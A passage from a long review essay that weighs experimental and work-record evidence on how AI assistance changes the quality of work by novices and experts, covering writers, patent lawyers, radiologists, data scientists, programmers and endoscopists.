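AI completely closed the gap in planning, and marketers and technologists with AI scored higher than writers without it. In writing, AI brought the marketers level with the writers but hardly changed the technologists' scores. The technologists scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, according to Harvard Business Review. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports their score with AI as 3.42, but the difference between the two reports is too small to matter.

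Many technologists pasted the AI's text into their articles without adapting it, so their score of 3.4 is probably close to what the AI's draft would have scored unedited. That would mean the writers and marketers added about half a point through their own choices and edits. The marketers could do this because they knew what a good article looked like, even though they had never written one. The skill that mattered may have been recognising good work, which people can apparently learn without doing the work themselves. This counts against the view that only someone who can reproduce a result can judge it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference among 20 professionals. Novices more often copied and skimmed, while experts more often broke the work into parts and reviewed it critically.

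It is less clear why planning was easier. The interviews suggested that people only had to recognise whether a topic was good enough, which takes less expertise than finding the right words. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, told Rand that planning follows a template, which suits technical people, while writing is less structured. The experiment had only two tasks, so it can't separate these explanations. *The Cybernetic Teammate* found a comparable benefit in early creative work. In that experiment, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new products alone or with a colleague, and individuals with AI did as well as teams without it.

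The technologists at IG wrote articles as well with AI as they could alone. Rand reports that AI cut the average time for writing an article from 87 minutes to 22, and for planning one from 63 to 23. If the technologists saved as much time as the average participant, they wrote their articles in about a quarter of the time. The company would be worse off only if it let them replace writers who score half a point higher.

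There were only 12 writers. If half of them had AI, each group's average rests on about six people, and one unusually good article would shift it noticeably. The grades also measured clarity and competence. The brand task showed that clear, competent work can easily be wrong, so an article about investing could score well and still contain a false claim.

### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

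All these experiments measured what people produced with AI, except during the outages in customer support. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people could do without AI after using it for three months.

The experiment included 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms. 박정환, writing on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the design in detail in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers access to InFlow, an AI writing tool that Google was developing, which could rewrite passages, insert text and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept using their usual legal software. The researchers counted lawyers with at least seven years' experience as seniors and the rest as juniors.

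After about ten days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an invented device. They had the inventor's notes and drawings, and only the AI group could use AI. Then, in a final task without AI, everyone had to correct a patent draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses. Some typical errors are hard for anyone outside the field to see. For example, words such as "must" or "essential" can narrow what the patent protects.

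Six lawyers from another firm graded the work, two for each piece, without knowing who had used AI. They scored whether the patent would hold up in court, described the invention accurately, was flexible where that helps the client, and was complete and clear.

| Task | Group | Effect of having had AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting with AI, day 10 | All | 0.34 standard deviations better |
| Drafting with AI, day 90 | All | 0.38 standard deviations better |
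| Correcting a draft without AI, day 90 | Seniors | 0.45 standard deviations better |
| Correcting a draft without AI, day 90 | Juniors | No average gain |

A gain of 0.34 standard deviations would raise a lawyer in the middle of the group without AI by about ten percentage points in the ranking. Juniors gained more than seniors on the drafting tasks. But juniors who had used AI were on average no better at finding errors by themselves than those who hadn't. Their scores also spread out, with more at both the high and low ends, as Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

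An AI had written the faulty draft, so the final task resembles checking a delegated result. Three months with AI seem to have made seniors better at such checking. They show no sign of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, perhaps because they revised drafts every day and didn't just watch. Three months is too short to rule out a slower decline.

The evidence about juniors is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Only 24 juniors did the final task, 17 who had used AI and 7 who hadn't. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for groups this small at about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the experiment detecting it. The margin for the seniors' gain is about 0.5. For the difference between the seniors' and juniors' gains, which is the basis for claims of unequal learning, the margin is about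 1.0, more than twice the difference itself. The published analysis may be somewhat more precise than this calculation, but it can't make up for having only seven people in a group.

The researchers had hoped for more participants, and their preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 lawyers started the programme and 91 completed it. About a third dropped out in both the AI group and the group without AI, which makes it less likely that dropouts explain the results.

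Google funded and ran the experiment and supplied the tool. Autor's six co-authors work there, and the participating firms draft patents for the company. These ties are a reason for caution about how well the tool performed in drafting. They are less of a concern for the final task, because the reported result is awkward for a company that sells AI tools.

Other research on learning has found both harm and benefit. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their practice grades by 48 percent but lowered their later exam results by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions mostly avoided the harm. Support agents kept some of their gains even though their assistant offered finished replies. They may have learned from seeing straight away which replies worked.

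### Can the tool's reliability explain the differences?

*Verified, not generated* applies its argument about who has to screen AI output to these workplace studies. On this view, less skilled workers gain if the AI passes on expert practice or is reliably right, and lose if they have to pick out the good parts of its output themselves.

The customer-support results fit the idea well, since the assistant passed on the methods of top performers. The results for office writing and the shoe task fit because the AI was good at those tasks. The Kenyan results fit best, but the paper drew on them in forming the idea, so they can't independently test it.

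The paper's own evidence comes from an economics course with 85 students in each of two years. In the second year, students got podcasts, questions and study guides for half of the course, all made by AI and checked by a tutor. Compared with the other half of the course, marks rose by 2.34 out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the lowest fifth of the marks. The proposal predicts this, but no students got unchecked material, so extra study guides of any kind might have helped the weaker students just as much. Students may also have moved revision time to the half that had the new material.

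The patent drafts fit the proposal less well. Juniors gained more than seniors, even though they used a general writing tool and had to decide which of its suggestions to keep. Inferring from this gain that the tool was reliable enough for short drafts would make the proposal very hard to refute, because any tool that helps weaker workers would then count as reliable. Researchers therefore have to establish how often the AI is right before they see who gains. Dell'Acqua and colleagues came close by testing GPT-4 on both tasks in advance, but different people did the two tasks, and the main result for the brand task is an average.

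The IG experiment only partly fits. The technologists had to judge the AI's wording and couldn't, but their work stayed about the same instead of getting worse. That makes sense if the AI's draft was about as good as what they would have written, because poor judgement would then keep them from improving the result without making it worse.

The proposal also doesn't explain why some strong performers do worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz with law school exams, in which AI greatly improved the weakest students' results and lowered those of stronger students. The legal blog Midwest Frontier AI describes a 2026 trial with about 100 law students that found a similar pattern, although the evidence that the best students did worse is less certain. The most skilled support agents also did slightly worse work with AI.

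Simple averaging accounts for these cases. Suppose a fraction *k* of the final result comes from the AI and the rest from the person. Then

quality with AI = (1 − *k*) × own quality + *k* × AI's quality

and subtracting the person's own quality gives

gain = *k* × (AI's quality − own quality)

Weaker people gain more because they start further below the AI, and anyone who starts above it loses. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the output. The plans at IG fit it closely. Writers outscored technologists by 0.80 points without AI but by only 0.07 with it, which implies that *k* was about 0.9 and that the AI's own plans would have scored roughly 4.15. The formula then predicts 4.05 for the marketers, who scored 4.18.

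Averaging doesn't explain the results on tasks that need judgement. If *k* had also been 0.9 for the articles, the half-point gap between writers and technologists with AI would imply a gap of more than five points without AI, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The people who could improve the AI's text evidently did so. Averaging can't explain the Kenyan results either, because it implies that weaker people should gain more from the same advice.

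AI probably has two effects. It pulls everyone towards its own level, which helps weaker people if they are below that level. It also helps stronger people, who have the judgement to keep the good parts of its output and discard the rest. Which effect is larger depends on how good the AI is and how much of its output has to be discarded. As models improve, the first effect should matter more for tasks they do well, and some people who used to be above the AI's level will be below it.

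Recent work with AI agents offers tentative evidence that the worker's judgement still matters. Riva and colleagues report on *CollabSkill* (Shao and colleagues, 2026), which paired professionals with one of five agents in 386 sessions. Workers in the top quarter did better with the agent than the agent did alone in 74 percent of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in only 27 percent. But the researchers ranked workers by their results in these same sessions, so the top group would have beaten the agent more often even if the results were pure luck. Less skilled workers also came to trust the agents more after using them, which would be a concern if these workers really do get worse results than the agents would alone.

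A better test, which none of the experiments above ran, would give weak and strong workers the same AI suggestions and randomize whether an expert had first removed the bad ones. If the proposal is right, removing them should help the weak workers more.

### What counts as a weaker worker

The studies also disagree because they compare different people.

| Study | How it identified weaker workers | Who gained more with AI |
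| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer support | Lower skill or less experience on the job | Weaker |
| Office writing | Lower grade on one earlier task | Weaker |
| Consultants, shoe task | Lower score on one earlier task | Weaker |
| Kenyan businesses | Worse business results | Stronger |
| IG, planning | Different occupation | Weaker |
| IG, writing | Different occupation | Marketers caught up, technologists did not |
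| Patent drafting | Less than seven years in practice | Weaker |

Most of the "weaker" workers in these experiments could already do the task to standard. Boston Consulting Group hires about 1 percent of its applicants, so a consultant in the bottom half of the sample is still very good at the job. A patent lawyer with five years' experience counts as a junior but drafts real patents for clients. When AI helps these people more than their colleagues, the finding compares competent workers with excellent ones, and it is risky to extend it to someone with no experience of the work.

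The technologists at IG come closest to true novices, and they gained a lot in planning and nothing in writing. This is thin evidence about novices in general, since it comes from 40 people and two tasks. The Kenyan business owners are harder to classify as novices or experts, because poor business results may reflect poor judgement, but also a bad location or a lack of money.

Seven years in practice also doesn't guarantee that a lawyer is good at finding errors, and some juniors may be better at it than many seniors. If so, grouping lawyers by years of experience obscures the effect of skill. Differences in skill might also explain why the juniors' scores spread out after three months with AI, if those who already had good judgement learned from the tool while the others relied on it. That group had only 17 people, so this is a guess.

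## Experiments on who notices and repairs AI errors

Most of these experiments graded only the finished work, so they can't show whether a person missed an error or the AI's output had none. Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure checking skill directly. Some plant wrong answers, and others choose a task that the AI usually gets wrong.

### A model that only rediscovers its own rule

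Ma and colleagues chose a task of the second kind. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants worked with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't show who had left, as stated in the written task, so the participant or the agent had to invent a substitute for that information.

When the researchers pasted the task into the agent, the result was worthless because of what data scientists call label leakage. Suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as a leaver, then trains a model to predict leavers from measures of working time that include those same hours. The model can be right more than 90 percent of the time just by reproducing the ten-hour rule, without containing any information about who actually quits.

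Repairing the error takes some understanding of the data. The person can withhold from the model the variables that define a leaver, or define leavers using data from a later week than the one the model learns from. Removing a combined "risk score" while keeping the numbers that went into it doesn't help.

Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices based on their own ratings of their experience and confidence in data science. The eight experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer.

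| | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 8 | 12 |
| Finished a working model with example results | 2 | 6 |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Submitted models with the flaw | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Caught the flaw or deliberately avoided it | 2 | 0 |

None of the 11 people who submitted a flawed model noticed the flaw. The two who caught or avoided it were both data scientists, which fits the expertise claim. But most experts who built a model also got it wrong, and one more flawed model would have made their failure rate higher than the novices'. Two novices submitted models without the flaw but showed no sign of knowing about it, so they were probably lucky.

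How people worked seems to have mattered as much as what they knew. Four participants, all experts, challenged the agent's choices when they reviewed its work, and these four included the two who dealt with the flaw. Another expert, who said they don't "verify thousands of lines of code" in their normal work either, handed everything to three subordinate agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding.

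Novices often had no way to challenge the agent. One designer sent two prompts, one giving the task and one asking whether the result met all the requirements. Another novice had several agents criticise each other's work. Both submitted complete notebooks that contained the flaw. A third read the agent's output closely but admitted that they "cannot really pick out issues" and said they would keep reading.

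Careful checking slowed the experts down. The notebooks of the four who challenged the agent were 16 percent complete on average, compared with 79 percent for the nine people who only skimmed its work. The company gives job applicants several days to do this task without AI, so at work the four would probably have finished late rather than not at all.

The researchers planted eight defects in a plan and a finished analysis, which participants then reviewed without AI. In at least one of the two documents, 14 of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use the product, although the question was how many people used it. Almost nobody caught the defects that required comparing a statement with the evidence for it. Nobody noticed that the text described a data-cleaning step the code didn't perform, or that it discussed what a negative correlation would mean when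 the actual correlation was practically zero. The published counts don't separate experts from novices, but no expert caught these two defects.

This small study covered one task with a tight deadline, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses. Its evidence that experts can miss a basic flaw is more convincing than its measurement of how much more they notice.

Novices do notice some problems. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Shakiba and Chaffey collected journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times. In 74 percent of these cases, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complicated, and in 17 percent it contained an error. The students therefore reported about 29 errors in 962 exchanges. Nobody checked how many they missed, so the low number may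 reflect good AI output or poor checking.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical images make better tests, because researchers can know the right answer and decide what the "AI" suggests. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories that guide follow-up care. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

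| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy if 5% of suggestions were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% | 80% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes Dratsch as surprised that the AI's errors affected even this group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience.

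The last column is a calculation that assumes radiologists would treat each suggestion as they did in the experiment. With so few wrong suggestions, the advantage of experience shrinks from almost 10 percentage points, at the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, to just under 4 before rounding. The real advantage could be larger or smaller, since people may check less when errors are rare.

The fall from 80 to 20 percent also doesn't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions, because nobody read the same images unaided and correct suggestions may have raised the first number. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans under both conditions. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless structures as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers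 called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These totals imply three readers in each group, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may not hold in a larger sample.

Fairly short training in a task may help people notice AI errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists in which wrong AI estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases. Advanced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones.

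Less evidence supports training in how to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who saw language-model advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who saw advice without them. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

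An AI can also mislead experts by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten professional readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Omissions are also the hardest errors to check for in legal summaries and clinical notes, but in this study the evidence was on the screen in front of the readers.

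### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw images of skin with an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation for it, such as similar images, a heat map of the important regions or text written by a language model. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

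Lay people became more accurate with AI. Zewe writes in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that this was largely because they deferred to a system that was usually right. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says a wrong prediction hurt them more than a right one helped.

Both can be true if the AI is right often enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a right prediction raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30. The AI then leaves average accuracy unchanged if it is right 75 percent of the time, and raises it by 6 points if it is right 90 percent of the time. A novice's average gain is therefore a poor guide to what happens in any single case, such as when the AI calls a malignant mole harmless.

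The participants who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Lay people deferred most when a language model explained the prediction. They found vague explanations more convincing and were more confident in their wrong answers. These results roughly match the expertise claim. The physicians mostly resisted wrong predictions, and did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from their tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the diseases that might explain what they saw. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Giving one's own answer first is a simple precaution, but it means doing at least part of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

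### Can expertise itself mislead?

In *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, rlsutter argues that expertise can give people a false sense of security. A senior researcher learns to spot weak work by reading junior colleagues' drafts, where a clumsy citation or an odd claim suggests that the writer didn't understand the source. AI makes different mistakes, such as inventing a citation with a plausible journal, date and list of authors. The expert then sees none of the usual warning signs and feels as confident as when reading a competent colleague's work. Reviewing hundreds of AI reports doesn't correct this if nobody tells the expert which ones were wrong.

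The argument is plausible and would explain how experienced people can approve a polished but circular model. But the essay's main experimental evidence, the mammography experiment, doesn't test it. The wrong suggestions in that experiment were categories, so there was no fluent text to mislead the radiologists, and the most experienced ones resisted the suggestions best. The essay also claims that experts who haven't practised checking AI will approve more of its output than novices who have had to check everything. None of the experiments here made that comparison.

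The physicians who were misled by a language model's advice despite their training are better evidence for it. Sánchez suggests that such advice is hard to check because it arrives as a finished conclusion. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but testing a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. On this view, experts make mistakes because proper checking takes so much work that they are tempted to look for familiar warning signs instead. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert, which suggests the problem isn't peculiar to AI.

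### Learning to debug with and without AI

Even if experts check better today, people who learn their job with AI may not acquire the same skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that run several operations at once. The researchers randomly assigned them to build two small features with or without an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

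The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67 percent. A rough calculation that assumes equal groups puts the true gap between 4 and 30 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill a person needs to check and repair AI-written programs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance.

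Anthropic suspects that programmers learned the most from errors. Those without AI ran into more of them and had to work out the cause. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
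| Had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Got code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who left the checking to the AI were the slowest and learned the least. The table doesn't show that working differently would have helped them, because participants chose how to work, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been struggling anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

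The programmers took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would have known a month later. It also tested a skill they didn't yet have. A programmer who learned to debug years ago might lose nothing by delegating a small feature.

Practising with AI can also improve unaided judgement. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments in which medical novices looked for lung cancer on CT scans. In one, some novices had AI help with the first 15 cases and none with the last 15. On those last cases, they were 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had help. In the other experiment, novices departed from the AI's prediction about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, but only 16 to 23 percent of the time when it was right.

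The kind of help probably explains much of the difference from the programming experiment. The AI gave the novices a mostly reliable estimate of the probability of cancer, sometimes with the features behind it, but they still had to study the scan and decide. The programmers could get the finished code without understanding it. Some of the AI help during practice also had a drawback, because novices who had it then, but not in training, raised fewer false alarms and missed more actual cancers.

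### Colonoscopies after three months of AI

Bainbridge worried that experienced people would lose skill, and the best-known evidence for that comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. Sánchez reports that researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

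Before AI was introduced, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the doctors had become worse, then in about 6 of every 100 patients they were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

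The design can't establish that using AI eroded the doctors' skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign procedures to the before and after periods, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention because they were used to AI drawing a box around anything suspicious. Inattention would be just as bad for the patient but much easier to reverse.

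In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news report, Lenharo (2026) describes AI-driven loss of skill as starting to happen. There is very little evidence of this for experienced physicians. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured their unaided performance after they had worked with AI. The senior patent lawyers, by contrast, became better at correcting a faulty draft after three months with AI. They had been rewriting text every day, while the doctors had used AI to help them notice things in the first place.

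Any loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against what the AI adds when it is on. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, a similar system raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A clinic that always uses such a system could therefore detect adenomas in more patients than before, even if its doctors got worse at finding them unaided. It would do worse than before when the system was down, or when the system failed to mark an adenoma that a more alert doctor would have seen.

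### When the AI's judgement is better

In some tasks, AI now has better judgment than the experts who would check it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used it gave the two groups median scores of 76 and 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would have done better on these cases by submitting its answers. Nobody measured why access to GPT-4 didn't help, but the physicians may have rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

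Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI.

Expert review can make results worse when an AI is already very accurate, partly because there are few errors to fix and many correct answers to reject by mistake. Suppose an expert notices half of the AI's errors, wrongly rejects 5 percent of its correct answers, and correctly redoes 70 percent of the answers they reject. If the AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the expert fixes 70 errors and replaces 12 correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 58. If the AI gets 980 right, the same expert fixes 7 errors and introduces about 15, a net loss of about 8. To avoid that loss, the expert would have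 to overrule the AI much more selectively, for instance only when they could point to a definite mistake.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared the judgement of human experts and AI in AI research. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and couldn't use AI to plan or interpret their experiments.

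Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The comparison was demanding because it set the AI's average over several attempts against the best of at least two experts. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human one.

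Experts may still have something to add. Every problem came with a fast, reliable score, which is rare in real research and makes bad ideas easy to discard. Jaffe and Sherburn gave an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, four of the problems with the scoring method hidden. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores.

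Experts were also better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher could let the AI choose the experiments and insist on repeating them, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test people and AI working together.

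## Evidence from work records

Experiments can measure time and errors precisely, but only for the people researchers manage to recruit and the tasks those people do. AI companies and websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, have records of hundreds of thousands of people doing work they chose themselves. Nobody has to give up AI to be included in these records, so they are not affected by the kind of refusals that weakened METR's second experiment.

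Most evidence from work records is about programming, because programmers leave unusually detailed records. A typical record shows when someone sent a prompt, how much code they added and whether a project accepted it. It doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI, which is *H* in the break-even formula, and it rarely shows how skilled the person is or whether the result was right. Researchers have to infer these things, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they do it.

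### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it until 1 July. During the suspension, the strongest Claude model available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment, because an outside event, rather than users' own choices, changed which models they could use.

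Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and, as far as the records show, never Fable 5. Hua identified who used which model from a line naming the model that Claude Code can add to a pull request. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project within seven days.

Comparing the Fable users' merge rate with and without the model would be misleading if something else changed in the same weeks, such as people going on holiday. Hua therefore compared the change in their rate with the change in the other group's. To use invented numbers, if the Fable users' rate fell from 94 to 90 percent when they lost the model, and the other group's fell from 92 to 89 percent over the same days, only the extra percentage point would count as an effect of losing Fable 5. The method assumes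 that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also compared the same programmers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they switched models, for five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (confidence interval −1.9 to 0.2).

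The suspension result is less precise than one might expect from the number of programmers. Hua found a difference of 2.6 points between the weeks before the release and the suspension, even though nobody had Fable 5 in either period. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the effect of Fable 5. Many programmers also stopped naming Claude in their pull requests during the suspension, perhaps because they had moved to another company's agent. The suspension estimate uses only about 7 percent of the Fable users' pull requests, although including all of them gave a similarly small effect of 0.5 points.

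A more basic problem is that merging is a weak measure of quality. More than 90 percent of the pull requests were merged, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019, the programmers merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the person who delegated the work thought it was finished, whether they had made sure there were no errors or had overlooked one.

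About two-thirds of the pull requests were in the programmers' own projects, where probably nobody else would have reviewed handwritten code either, so these figures don't necessarily show that checking capacity is already scarce.

Hua also looked at the results of automatic tests, which don't depend on the programmer's opinion. Many projects run these tests on each pull request. About a fifth of the tested pull requests failed at least one, and that share barely changed after the upgrades. Test results are better evidence of quality than whether a pull request was merged, but tests only catch the problems somebody thought to test for.

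The merge rate also can't show whether a better model saves time. If Fable 5 turned a two-hour job into a one-hour job, the programmer would merge the result either way. The saving might appear as more pull requests. The Fable users opened 5.0 a day during the suspension and 5.2 after it. In the upgrades, programmers who switched to the new model merged 2.4 percent more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to 10.2 percent. That interval includes a gain of 10 percent, which would be worth half a day a week, so the paper's title claims more than its data can support.

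Hua suspects that programmers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. That would fit the break-even formula, because if *P* is already close to 1 for those tasks, a better model can hardly raise it. The benefit would come from delegating harder tasks, and Hua found no sign that people did so in the first week after an upgrade, but a week is a short time to learn what a new model can do. Since everyone in the study could still use some AI, the study doesn't test whether delegating is faster than working by hand.

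### Asking an AI how long the work would have taken

METR tried using an AI to estimate the missing *H*. Its analysis, written by Amy Deng and published in February 2026, covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Failed requests and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

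Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute blocks in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. The equivalent ratio for the returning programmers in METR's second experiment is about 1.2.

Deng considers these factors a soft upper bound and believes the true gains are substantially lower. Staff also estimated the time for 34 of the transcripts, and GPT-5's estimates were usually higher than theirs, though on average within a factor of two or three. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also estimated how long a generic engineer would take, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been faster.

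The factor also covers only the work people chose to do with Claude Code. In Deng's example, a researcher codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in 8 hours, a factor of 2.5 for the whole day.

The estimate of how much time people spent may also be too low. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing a message adds nothing to the count, so the method could miss a lot of checking. But it counts a single short message as ten minutes, which could make the estimate too high.

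When Deng asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them, all their answers were lower than the factors from the transcripts. Even these answers may be too high, because the programmers in METR's first experiment had overestimated their time savings.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to public code. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each contributor's working days.

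| Quarter | Working days | Days with over 12 hours of work | Days with over 24 hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, the last column shows days on which AI must have helped. Epoch AI highlights the rise from 2 to 8 percent over a year. The 2 percent figure comes from two days out of 101, but the increase since late 2025 is based on much more data.

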